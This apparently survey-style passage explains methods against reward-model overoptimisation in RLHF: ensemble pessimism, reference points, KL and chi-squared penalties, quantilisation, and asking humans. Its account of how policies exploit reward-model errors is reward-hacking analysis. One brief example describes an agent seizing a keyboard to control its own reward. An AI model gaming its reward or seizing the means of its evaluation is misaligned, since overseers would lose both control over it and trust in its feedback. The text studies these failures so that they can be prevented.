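- The robot saw each square as 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.
- The designer instead trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and attached rewards to its outputs.

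The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that optimised the reward exactly as written. This held even when it had no feature for lava, because reward functions that penalised lava indirectly were as probable as the one the designer had written. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The minimum can apply to the whole route or to each step separately. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar squares, worth 3 and −1 under one candidate and −1 and 3 under another. The whole route is worth 2 under both. A step-by-step minimum scores it at −2, because it uses a different candidate for each square. The step-by-step version proved more reliable in Lavaland. The authors suspect that this was because their samples were small. With the step-by-step version, a sample needs only one candidate that gives lava a low reward, rather than one that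 gives every doubtful terrain a low reward at once.

The downside of this caution did not appear in Lavaland, because the only unfamiliar terrain there was harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid something good that it had never seen, "like a giant pot of gold". If an unfamiliar square had a 90% chance of being worth 10 points and a 10% chance of being worth −1, its mean would be 8.9, but a robot that planned for the worst case would stay away. The robot also becomes more cautious as the number of samples increases. If the posterior for the square's value is standard normal, the lowest of 10 samples averages about −1.5 and the lowest of 1,000 about −3.2.

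### Rewards need a reference point

Where each reward model's zero lies can change which answer has the best worst case, but not which has the highest average. Human choices reveal only differences between rewards, so a developer could set each model's zero by giving one answer a score of 0. If that answer is A in the earlier table of five reward models, the lowest scores are 0 for A, −2 for B and −1 for C, so the worst-case rule chooses A. If it is B, the lowest scores are −2 for A, 0 for B and −2.3 for C, so the rule chooses B. If it is C, the rule chooses C.

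This happens because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, the option used as the zero scores 0 under every candidate reward function, so another option can beat it only by being better under all of them. None of the three answers is better than another under all five models.

A penalty on variance has the same weakness. Subtracting 10 from every score the first model gives for this prompt would not change its predictions about human choices. But it would make C win under a rule that scores each answer by its mean minus half its variance. C would score about −4.1, compared with −6.5 for B and −9.0 for A.

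Choosing a zero therefore means choosing what the system does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three choices:

- *The initial state.* If staying at the start is worth 0 under every candidate, a robot that is very unsure about everything else stays where it is.
- *Behaviour in training.* If the average features from training are worth 0, an unsure robot tries to reproduce what it would have done there.
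- *A normalising constant.* Subtracting log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ from each candidate's score compares a route with all the alternatives under that candidate. The robot then picks a route that does relatively well under every one of them.

Training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The authors expected the best choice to vary with the situation. With the normalising constant, the worst scores for answers A, B and C are about −3.3, −2.5 and −2.6, so B scores slightly higher than C and is chosen. All the remedies make the zero less arbitrary, but they can still lead to different choices.

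For language models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that models may settle on different constants for the same prompt, which makes a minimum or a median across them meaningless. They add a small penalty to the training loss for each compared pair:

η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

The penalty pushes each model to give the two answers in a comparison scores that average zero. If the scores differ by 2, for example, only −1 and 1 avoid the penalty. Reward models trained on absolute ratings of single answers, such as labels for factual accuracy, don't need this correction.

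A poor choice of zero point for the reward can also make a system look far more uncertain than it is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the weight of the second feature, so the uncertainty about either answer's total reward has no limit. But the first feature cannot affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to both rewards. Subtracting a reference vector from every answer's features solves the problem. If the reference is (1, 0), the first answer becomes (0, 1), and its reward depends only on the weight that the comparison measures. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

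### Four ways to lower a score

Two of the most common rules for language models come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained several reward models R₁ to R_k and combined the scores cautiously. *Worst-case optimisation* (WCO) uses the lowest score:

R_WCO(x, y) = min over i of R_i(x, y)

WCO doesn't overestimate an answer as long as at least one model in the ensemble doesn't. Coste and colleagues see WCO's lack of a setting to tune as an advantage, but warn that its caution can reduce performance. The size of the ensemble is arguably a setting, since adding a model can lower the minimum score but never raise it.

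*Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* (UWO) subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models from their mean:

R_UWO(x, y) = mean of R_i(x, y) − λ · variance of R_i(x, y)

Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean allows some disagreement if the mean is high enough. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation instead, which doubles along with the mean.

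A *lower confidence bound* needs no ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies one to best-of-n by choosing the answer with the highest value of

r̂(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

where u is any measure of how uncertain the reward model is about the answer. If the posterior is normal and u is its standard deviation, λ = 1.64 gives a value that the true reward exceeds with 95% probability. The rule is only as good as u. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use how far an answer lies from the original model's answers in the reward model's internal representation, and prove that penalising this distance is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

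The fourth rule takes the worst case over a *confidence set*, a set of reward functions that contains the true one with high probability. Zhu and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their set contains every weight vector close enough to the best fit. It is narrow in directions the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. Each policy's score is its lowest expected reward over the set.

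In this rule the minimum applies to the whole policy, as it does to a whole route in Lavaland. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that their version of the rule is less conservative than a penalty on each answer. They argue that too much pessimism obscures how a policy should improve. Rules of this kind are less conservative because a single reward function has to be the worst case for all prompts at once. If one candidate overrates long answers and another overrates formal ones, no single candidate gives a pessimistic reward to both kinds. But if every answer is long, the same candidate can be the worst case for all of them, and the policy takes the full penalty for uncertainty about length.

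Zhang and colleagues also subtract the reward of reference answers, which may be good answers written by people or answers from the original model. Any uncertainty shared equally by the new and reference answers then cancels out. If the reference answers are reasonably good, the objective still favours moving the policy towards them even when the reward model is very uncertain.

Barla and colleagues apply worst-case pessimism to DPO, which has no separate reward model. They divide the preference data into several parts and train a policy on each with a modified form of DPO. Each policy implies a reward, which they centre by subtracting its average over the answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. They then use the lowest centred reward, which makes an answer's probability proportional to the smallest probability any policy gives it, after an adjustment for the centring.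 The system generates a draft from one policy and accepts it more often if the other policies also give it a high probability. It therefore takes longer to respond when the policies disagree.

### Why a lower bound can be enough

In the main theoretical argument for pessimism, J(π) is the true return of a policy, Ĵ(π) is its estimate and u(π) is a bound on the estimate's error. A pessimistic system chooses the policy with the highest lower bound on true return, Ĵ(π) − u(π).

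The estimate for the best policy π* is at most u(π*) too low, and its lower bound subtracts another u(π*), so that bound is at least J(π*) − 2u(π*). The system picks the policy with the highest lower bound, and that policy's true return is at least its lower bound. Its true return is therefore at most 2u(π*) below that of the best policy.

The bound does not depend on the uncertainty about any other policy. If the estimate for the best policy is accurate to within 0.3 points, the loss is at most 0.6, even if the estimates for other policies are wrong by 10. A system that maximises Ĵ has no such guarantee, because it may pick a policy whose estimate is 10 points too high. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so a pessimistic system does nearly as well as the best behaviour that its data cover well.

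Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference can be permanent. In a problem they construct with four possible actions, a policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The first policy's loss can persist when an answer appears in only one comparison, because that answer may win by luck and more data about other answers will not correct its score.

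The guarantee holds only if the error is no larger than u(π). If people's choices consistently favour flattery, the confidence set may exclude the true reward, and the lower bound for flattering answers will be too high. Zhu and colleagues prove their results for linear rewards and note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. Barla and colleagues' guarantee covers finite lists of prompts and answers.

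### A formula that links the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive several of these rules from one formula. Let p be the posterior distribution of an answer's reward. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The answer's pessimistic reward is

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The solution follows the same steps as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is a distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. When this goes back into the expression, the reward terms cancel, and the minimum is

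−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Statisticians call this the entropic risk measure. Three of the rules are limits or approximations of it:

- As β grows, any departure from p becomes too expensive, and the formula approaches the *mean*.
- As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives *WCO*.
- If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is *UWO* with λ = 1/(2β).

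Hahami and colleagues present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default because it uses the coefficient β that already appears in the KL penalty on the policy. It also adjusts correctly when the reward scale changes. But the penalty on the policy is different from the penalty on the adversary, and they say they set the two equal for simplicity, so the justification for the default depends on that choice.

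The next table applies the rules to A, B and C with β = 1. It assumes that the five models have the same zero point, for instance because developers set each model's score for the same standard reply to 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 | B |
| WCO | 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.00 | A |
| UWO with λ = 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.13 | −0.30 | A |
| Entropic formula | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.34 | A |

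All three pessimistic rules choose A, giving up a little expected reward to avoid the risk in B. A KL penalty makes the change smaller. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, the entropic scores result in A 52% of the time, C 27% and B 21%, compared with 39% for B under the mean scores.

UWO gives C a score of −0.30, although no model scores it below 0. Four models score C at 0.2 or less, and the fifth scores it at 4.0. An unusually high score raises the variance just as an unusually low one does, so the 4.0 lowers C's UWO score. The entropic formula ranks C above B because C's lowest scores are higher than B's. With β = 0.1, UWO's score for C falls to about −11, while the entropic score is 0.11. Hahami and colleagues object that no distribution over the models' scores could justify a value below all of them.

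They still recommend the UWO form as the default for small ensembles. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, and finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and in a small ensemble it tends to lower the reward too little. For a case like C, taking the larger of the UWO score and the lowest model score would remove the absurd result, but would not improve the variance estimate.

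### Why the sign can flip

A small change in the reasoning turns this pessimism into optimism. *Control as inference* treats choosing an action as a probability problem. It defines a hypothetical event called success, which has probability exp(r/β) when the reward is r, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible reward is 0. The policy is the distribution over answers given success.

With a known reward, Bayes' rule gives the usual optimal policy, the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β). With an uncertain reward, the probability of success becomes E[exp(r/β)], which leads to the optimistic formula from the discussion of averaging, β log E[exp(r/β)]. This formula gives B a score of about 2.10, while the pessimistic version gives it 0.08.

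The sign flips because success is evidence about the reward as well as about the answer. Suppose a safe answer is certainly worth −1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 0 or −4. With β = 1, the safe answer succeeds 37% of the time and the risky one 51% of the time, even though the risky answer has a lower mean reward of −2. If the risky answer succeeds, it was probably worth 0, and the policy in effect relies on that. But choosing an answer can't make the favourable reward function true. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless accept the optimistic result as the correct inference under this model of success.

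Optimism is useful when the system can still learn from its mistakes. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes an algorithm that repeatedly draws one answer from its current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a human preference between them and refits the reward. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty before updating the policy. If an uncertain answer is bad, the next comparisons will lower its score. When the reward model is fixed, no new comparisons correct the error, and the policy continues to exploit it.

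### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

The rules so far all require someone to have described the candidates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) examines whether pessimism could prevent disasters that designers don't know how to describe. Its agent is a mathematical ideal that considers a vast range of *world-models*. Each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, so uncertainty about the reward is part of uncertainty about the world.

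The agent selects world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, a 95% pessimistic agent considers the first three and a 99% pessimistic agent considers all four. The cut-off is essential because, for any given plan, there is usually some possible model in which it earns nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

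A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it can also let a mentor act for it. Before each action, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. If the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

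The main safety result concerns any event that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − b) / (c · w)

where b is the degree of pessimism and w is the prior probability of the true world-model. To define c, Cohen and Hutter construct a twin of the true model. The twin makes identical predictions until the event happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Its prior probability is c times that of the true model.

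Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin stays c times as probable as the truth. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the twin on its list, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers to the mentor. If the mentor never causes the event either, the event never happens. The designers don't have to define the event or even recognise it, although they need some idea of how complex it is.

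The pessimism this requires can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee needs b to be 99.99999%, so the agent can ignore only one ten-millionth of its beliefs. Letting the mentor act for a long time first could make the true model much more probable, but even with w close to 1, b would have to be 99.999%.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example in which much less pessimism might be enough. An agent in Oxford may be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both hypotheses seriously would expect seizing the keyboard to earn a low reward if the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, so it would prefer to satisfy them. Cohen and Hutter warn that this argument is reassuring but not proved.

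The agent can improve on its mentor without doing anything the mentor has never done. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 point while tails earns half a point. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

The safety theorem does not distinguish between good and bad events. One of its corollaries, which Cohen and Hutter call "Change is useless", is that with high probability an unprecedented event has no value to the agent as a means of getting reward. The mechanism that stops the agent from causing a new kind of disaster would also stop it from using a new cure unless the mentor had used it first. Armstrong's objection to the minimum applies here too, since one improbable model can outweigh a large and likely benefit.

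Cohen shares some of these doubts. In a forum post about the paper, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, he writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. It would need more observations before it began to act, and it might never become much better than a human. It also can't be run in a complex world, because the calculations are intractable. Cohen suggests approximating it with an adversary that looks for simple world-models that fit the past but make the agent's plan look bad, though approximations like this might lose the guarantee. A reader of the post added that if stopping a disaster required an unprecedented step, the agent would leave that step to its mentor.

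## The third answer: stay close to behaviour already trusted

Pessimistic methods lower the reward where an uncertainty estimate is high, so they give little protection when every reward model makes the same mistake. The third answer limits how far the policy can move from a reference policy. Developers already know roughly how well the reference policy behaves, and people have usually compared answers like the ones it gives. The further a new policy moves from those answers, the less anyone knows about its quality or the reward model's accuracy. On this view, the safe amount of optimisation depends on the distance from trusted behaviour. Developers don't have to work out which high scores are mistakes, but the results depend heavily on how they measure that distance.

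### The KL penalty as a Bayesian update

The usual measure of distance from the reference policy is the KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that penalising this divergence is a form of Bayesian inference as well as a practical fix. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, which they call *distribution collapse*. With it, the optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r̂/β) and rescaled. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior over text and exp(r̂/β) acting as the evidence.

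Suppose the reference policy answers politely 20% of the time and rudely 80% of the time, and the reward model scores polite answers 2 points higher. With β = 1, this evidence multiplies the odds of a polite answer by about 7.4, so the new policy is polite 65% of the time. With β = 0.5 it is polite 93% of the time, and with β = 4 only 29%. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty (high β) gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

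Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target gives answers with swear words a probability of zero and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest. Developers can train a model towards this target, or sample from the old model and discard any answer that contains a swear word. If the chatbot then behaves badly, they can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to black-box agents, with whole sequences of states in place of single texts.

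Unlike a posterior over rewards, this prior records how often a model writes each answer, and a 1% frequency does not mean a 1% chance that people would like the answer. In reward learning, the evidence is people's choices, and more choices make the posterior narrower. Here the evidence is the reward model's score, which Korbak and colleagues take as given, so a 2-point gap in scores multiplies the odds by the same factor whether it rests on three comparisons or 30,000. A developer can combine the two kinds of inference by putting a posterior mean or a pessimistic reward into the exponent.

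Korbak and colleagues add that collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. This claim is doubtful, because someone who wants the shortest route through a maze needs only the best answer, and a complete reward would already include any preference for varied stories. The argument is stronger when the reward is incomplete, because the reference policy then preserves things the reward's designers left out, such as fluency.

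The penalty itself may also matter less than how far the policy moves from the trusted behaviour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties raised the estimated reward at a given divergence but not the true reward. Stopping training early at the same divergence would have achieved about the same true reward.

### Quantilisation

A *quantiliser*, proposed by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the policy more directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by estimated reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted source, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

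The guarantee takes two steps. Restricting γ to its top fraction q and rescaling multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to write down. Then

expected cost of the quantiliser = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted source.

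Suppose the trusted source causes some disaster once in 100,000 actions, and the estimated rewards of its actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| q | Average estimated reward | Upper limit on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |

If the disastrous action had the highest estimated reward, a maximiser would take it every time. Each further row of the table multiplies the risk by ten for a smaller gain in reward.

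No other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected estimated reward. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted source does, a harm caused only by that action would break the bound. The probability of each action can therefore be at most γ(a)/q, and a policy maximises expected estimated reward by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability until none is left.

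For a language model, a comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling answers to estimate the cut-off score, then discarding any answer below it. It adds that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because an answer is at most n times as likely to appear among n draws as in a single draw. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a quantiliser with q = 0.1, which has the same tenfold limit.

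The bound also applies to the amount by which a reward model overestimates an action's reward, so the model's accuracy determines how much optimisation is safe. If the overestimate averages 0.05 under the trusted source, then at q = 0.1 it averages at most 0.5, and the average true reward is at least 1.25. At q = 0.01, the average overestimate could reach 5, and the guaranteed average reward falls to −2.33. The best guarantee comes at a q of about 0.1. If the overestimate averaged 0.005 under the trusted source, the best q would be about 0.014, which permits much harder selection.

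This approach depends on the trusted source being good. *When to use quantilization* justifies that assumption by arguing that teachers writing a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If every action in the top 1% is harmful, the trusted source causes harm at least 1% of the time, and the bound for q = 0.01 allows the quantiliser to cause harm every time.

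MIRI mentions two further weaknesses. One is that the limit on expected harm can weaken when the system makes many decisions. Suppose a quantiliser with q = 0.5 makes 20 decisions, each between two options that the trusted source picks equally often. It takes the higher-scoring option every time, so it follows a sequence that the trusted source would produce about once in a million attempts. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, the limit rises from 2 times the trusted source's expected harm to about a million times. Ranking whole plans instead of single decisions would restore the original limit, but the system would have to evaluate far more possibilities.

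The other weakness appears when ordinary actions have very good or very bad results. A normal business decision might do 10 points of harm and 11 points of good. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could do up to 100 points of harm, and the bound does not guarantee that the good would increase in proportion.

A system that accepts any result above some threshold could meet that threshold by building a maximiser. Quantilisation may avoid this problem, because a quantiliser would be unlikely to build one if its trusted source of actions almost never would.

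### Small divergence, large change

A KL penalty doesn't impose this kind of ceiling. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy except that, with probability α, it gives one particular answer whose reference probability is p. Kwa and colleagues show that when α is small but much larger than p, the divergence is approximately

α · log(α / p)

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare the answer was. If the answer's original probability p is one in a million and its new probability α is 10%, the approximation gives about 1.15 and the exact divergence is about 1.06. That is less than the 1.8 for best-of-16, even though the answer has become 100,000 times as likely. If the answer had originally been a thousand times rarer, the divergence would have been about 1.75.

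If the reward model greatly overrates this answer, the policy can gain a high score while appearing to stay close. With heavy-tailed errors, the gain can be unlimited at almost no divergence. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that this would not help, because a policy could raise its score at the same divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers fall. They note that a reward with an upper limit would prevent unlimited gains, although an answer wrongly scored at that limit could still become common.

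### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the logarithm with the probability ratio itself. Their measure of how well the reference policy covers a new one is

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the average is over the new policy's own answers. C is 1 when the two policies agree, and (C − 1)/2 is the *chi-squared divergence*. The table compares best-of-16 with the policy that gives a one-in-a-million answer 10% of the time.

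| Measure | Best-of-16 | Rare answer 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 16 times | 100,000 times |
| C | 8.3 | about 10,000 |

By KL divergence, the second policy is closer to the reference. By C, it is more than a thousand times further away.

C limits how much a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate. If the model's errors have a root-mean-square size of e on the reference policy's answers, their average size on the new policy's answers is at most e · √C, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With e = 0.1, this limit is about 0.29 for best-of-16 and 10 for the policy with the rare answer. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this bound for reward gaps between new and reference answers. Penalising C therefore acts as a form of pessimism that doesn't require training an ensemble or building a confidence set.

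Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, which invalidates the algebra that lets DPO avoid training a separate reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the new penalty lets an answer become at most roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as under π_ref, compared with exp(R/β) times under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

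Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The fourth answer is also worth 0 and takes up the remaining probability. The data may well include neither rare answer, so the fitted reward may favour the wrong one.

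Suppose that happens with n = 100 and β = 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the policy gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and earns a reward of about 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.26. Under χPO's penalty, it gives that answer 3% of the time and earns about 0.47. Raising β would increase the KL policy's reward, but only to 0.42 at most. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the best β for each method, the KL policy approaches the safe answer's reward exponentially more slowly than the χPO policy as n grows.

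Their main theorem limits how far χPO can fall short of any other policy π*. Apart from factors for the reward's range and the number of candidate policies, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C(π*)/n). The guarantee is therefore strong against any policy the data cover well, while DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered candidate policy. To get this rate, developers must choose β to suit C(π*), which they don't know. Otherwise the bound is proportional to C(π*)/√n.

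The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared answers came from the reference policy, that the rewards implied by the candidate policies are bounded, and that the ideal penalised policy is one of the candidates. The first assumption is essential. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

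A small test compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline. With β = 0.05, both methods won about 56% of comparisons after one pass through the data. After four passes, χPO won 48% and DPO 38%. With β = 0.005, χPO stayed above 50% throughout, while DPO fell from 15% to below 1%. But at the same β, χPO also kept its policy much closer to the reference in KL divergence, so part of its advantage may come from the penalty's greater strength rather than its shape.

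### When the data came from somewhere else

The reference policy often isn't the source of the answers being compared. UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting point and still produce answers far from any that people or other judges compared.

Barla and colleagues designed their worst-case version of DPO, called PEPO, for this situation. It relies on agreement among policies trained on separate parts of the data, so it doesn't need a formula for the distribution that produced the answers. It still penalises KL divergence from the reference policy.

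PEPO also makes each policy more cautious by adding a positive shift inside DPO's logistic function, so that a smaller reward gap is enough to explain the recorded choices. In the theory, the shift equals the drop in an answer's log-odds when two losses are added to its record. If an answer won 3 of 4 comparisons, its log-odds fall from 1.10 to 0. If it won 300 of 400, they fall only from 1.10 to 1.08.

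Barla and colleagues prove that the shortfall depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, and developers don't need to know that coverage in advance. But the proof treats every answer to every prompt as separate, and the bound grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible answers. For 100 prompts with 1,000 possible answers each, that product is 100 million. The theorem would require 75 policies for 95% confidence in this case, but two or three were enough to stabilise performance in the experiments. Adding more made two of the models worse, because each policy then learned from less data. The theorem is therefore better as an explanation of the design than as a guarantee for a real language model, and extending it is an open problem.

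In the experiments, DPO improved for a few passes and then declined, while PEPO levelled off. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automatic judge, PEPO's answers beat the initial model's 76% of the time for a Llama model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for χPO. These tests used UltraFeedback, which violates χPO's assumption about the source of the data. In an artificial problem where the assumption held, the gap between the methods narrowed.

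### Less movement where reward models disagree

Distance and uncertainty can also enter the same constraint. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, limit

E[σ²(x, y) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

where σ² is the variance of the estimated reward, measured by disagreement among ten reward models. Making an answer more likely uses up more of the allowance if the models disagree about it.

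Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often. The first has an estimated reward of 2 with a variance of 4, and the second has an estimated reward of 1 with a variance of 0.5. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 gives the first answer 73% of the time. The weighted penalty with the same β reduces this to 28%. Banerjee and Gopalan's formula, which makes an answer's probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/(βσ²)), gives 18%, but it omits a term that matters when the variances differ. Even if the estimated rewards were equal, the weighted penalty would reduce the first answer's share from 50% to 22%, so it can push a policy away from uncertain answers as well as restrain movement towards them.

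Their theorem concerns a similar constraint, which limits the squared changes in probability, weighted by variance. If errors in the reward are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, and their variances are known, the chance that the trained policy does worse than the reference policy is no higher with this constraint than with an unweighted one. To make the comparison fair, they set the weighted constraint to be at least as strict as the unweighted one.

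The experiment supports the idea less well than it first appears. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 small GPT-2 policies with each method, tuned β so that both ended at the same KL divergence, and scored them with a larger reward model. The reference policy averaged 0.19, the variance-aware policies 0.22 and the ordinary ones 0.34. The variance-aware policies had a lower variance, 0.012 against 0.06, but gained only a fifth as much over the reference. Banerjee and Gopalan present the lower variance as a reduction in risk, but if the scores were roughly normal, about 39% of the variance-aware policies would fall below the reference average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones.

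### Inherited faults and forbidden improvements

All these methods preserve the faults of the reference policy because they stay close to it. If a trusted source does serious harm in 5% of its actions, the bound for a quantiliser with q = 0.1 allows it to do serious harm up to half the time. A language model that often flatters its users can stay very close to its starting point and still flatter them.

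Staying close to trusted behaviour can also rule out improvements that deserve confidence. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematical problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a proof checker gives correct solutions 1 point and all others 0. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would solve it at most once in 100 attempts. With β = 0.1, χPO's penalty would allow a correct solution about once in 1,100 attempts, while a KL penalty would allow one 69% of the time. The KL penalty lets a high reward make a rare answer common, which helps when the answer is good but gives weak protection when the reward model overrates it.

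One reply is that the limit should depend on how much people trust the reward. A proof checker makes few mistakes, so there is little reason to stay close to the original model's behaviour, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. A tighter limit makes sense for judgements of tone or honesty, where the reward model is less reliable. Variance weighting is meant to make this adjustment for each answer, but it depends on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong.

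If the reference policy is faulty, developers can choose better behaviour to stay close to. They can remove bad examples from the trusted distribution before optimising. They can also move in stages, making each new policy the next reference policy after people have judged its answers. These judgements teach the reward model about answers that the old policy seldom gave. Without them, the limits on harm multiply, so two rounds of quantilisation with q = 0.1 allow up to 100 times the original policy's expected harm. Huang and colleagues accept that fresh feedback reduces over-optimisation, but point out that it is expensive and often impractical to collect.

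## The fourth answer: keep the uncertainty and ask

Averaging, pessimism and staying close to trusted behaviour all use only the information the system has about the reward when optimisation begins. The fourth answer is to let people keep correcting the system's estimate of the reward. On this view, a posterior over rewards is most useful while it can still change, because the system can use it to work out when a question is worth a person's time.

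### What a question is worth

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The action's mean reward is 0, so a system that can learn nothing more has no reason to prefer either option. Now suppose the system can first ask a person, who answers reliably, but asking reduces its reward by 1. Half the time the person approves and the action earns 10, and otherwise the system does nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average.

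The posterior mean no longer settles the choice. An action that is certainly worth 0 has the same mean, but asking about it would only waste a point. In general, asking is the best option if

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) > c

where U is the action's unknown value and c is the cost of the question. The left-hand side is the *value of information*. With stakes of +10 and −10, the system should act at once if the chance of harm is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 90%, and do nothing if it is higher. If the bad outcome were −100 instead, asking would pay from a 1% chance of harm. The system becomes more careful as mistakes become more costly, without any added penalty for uncertainty.

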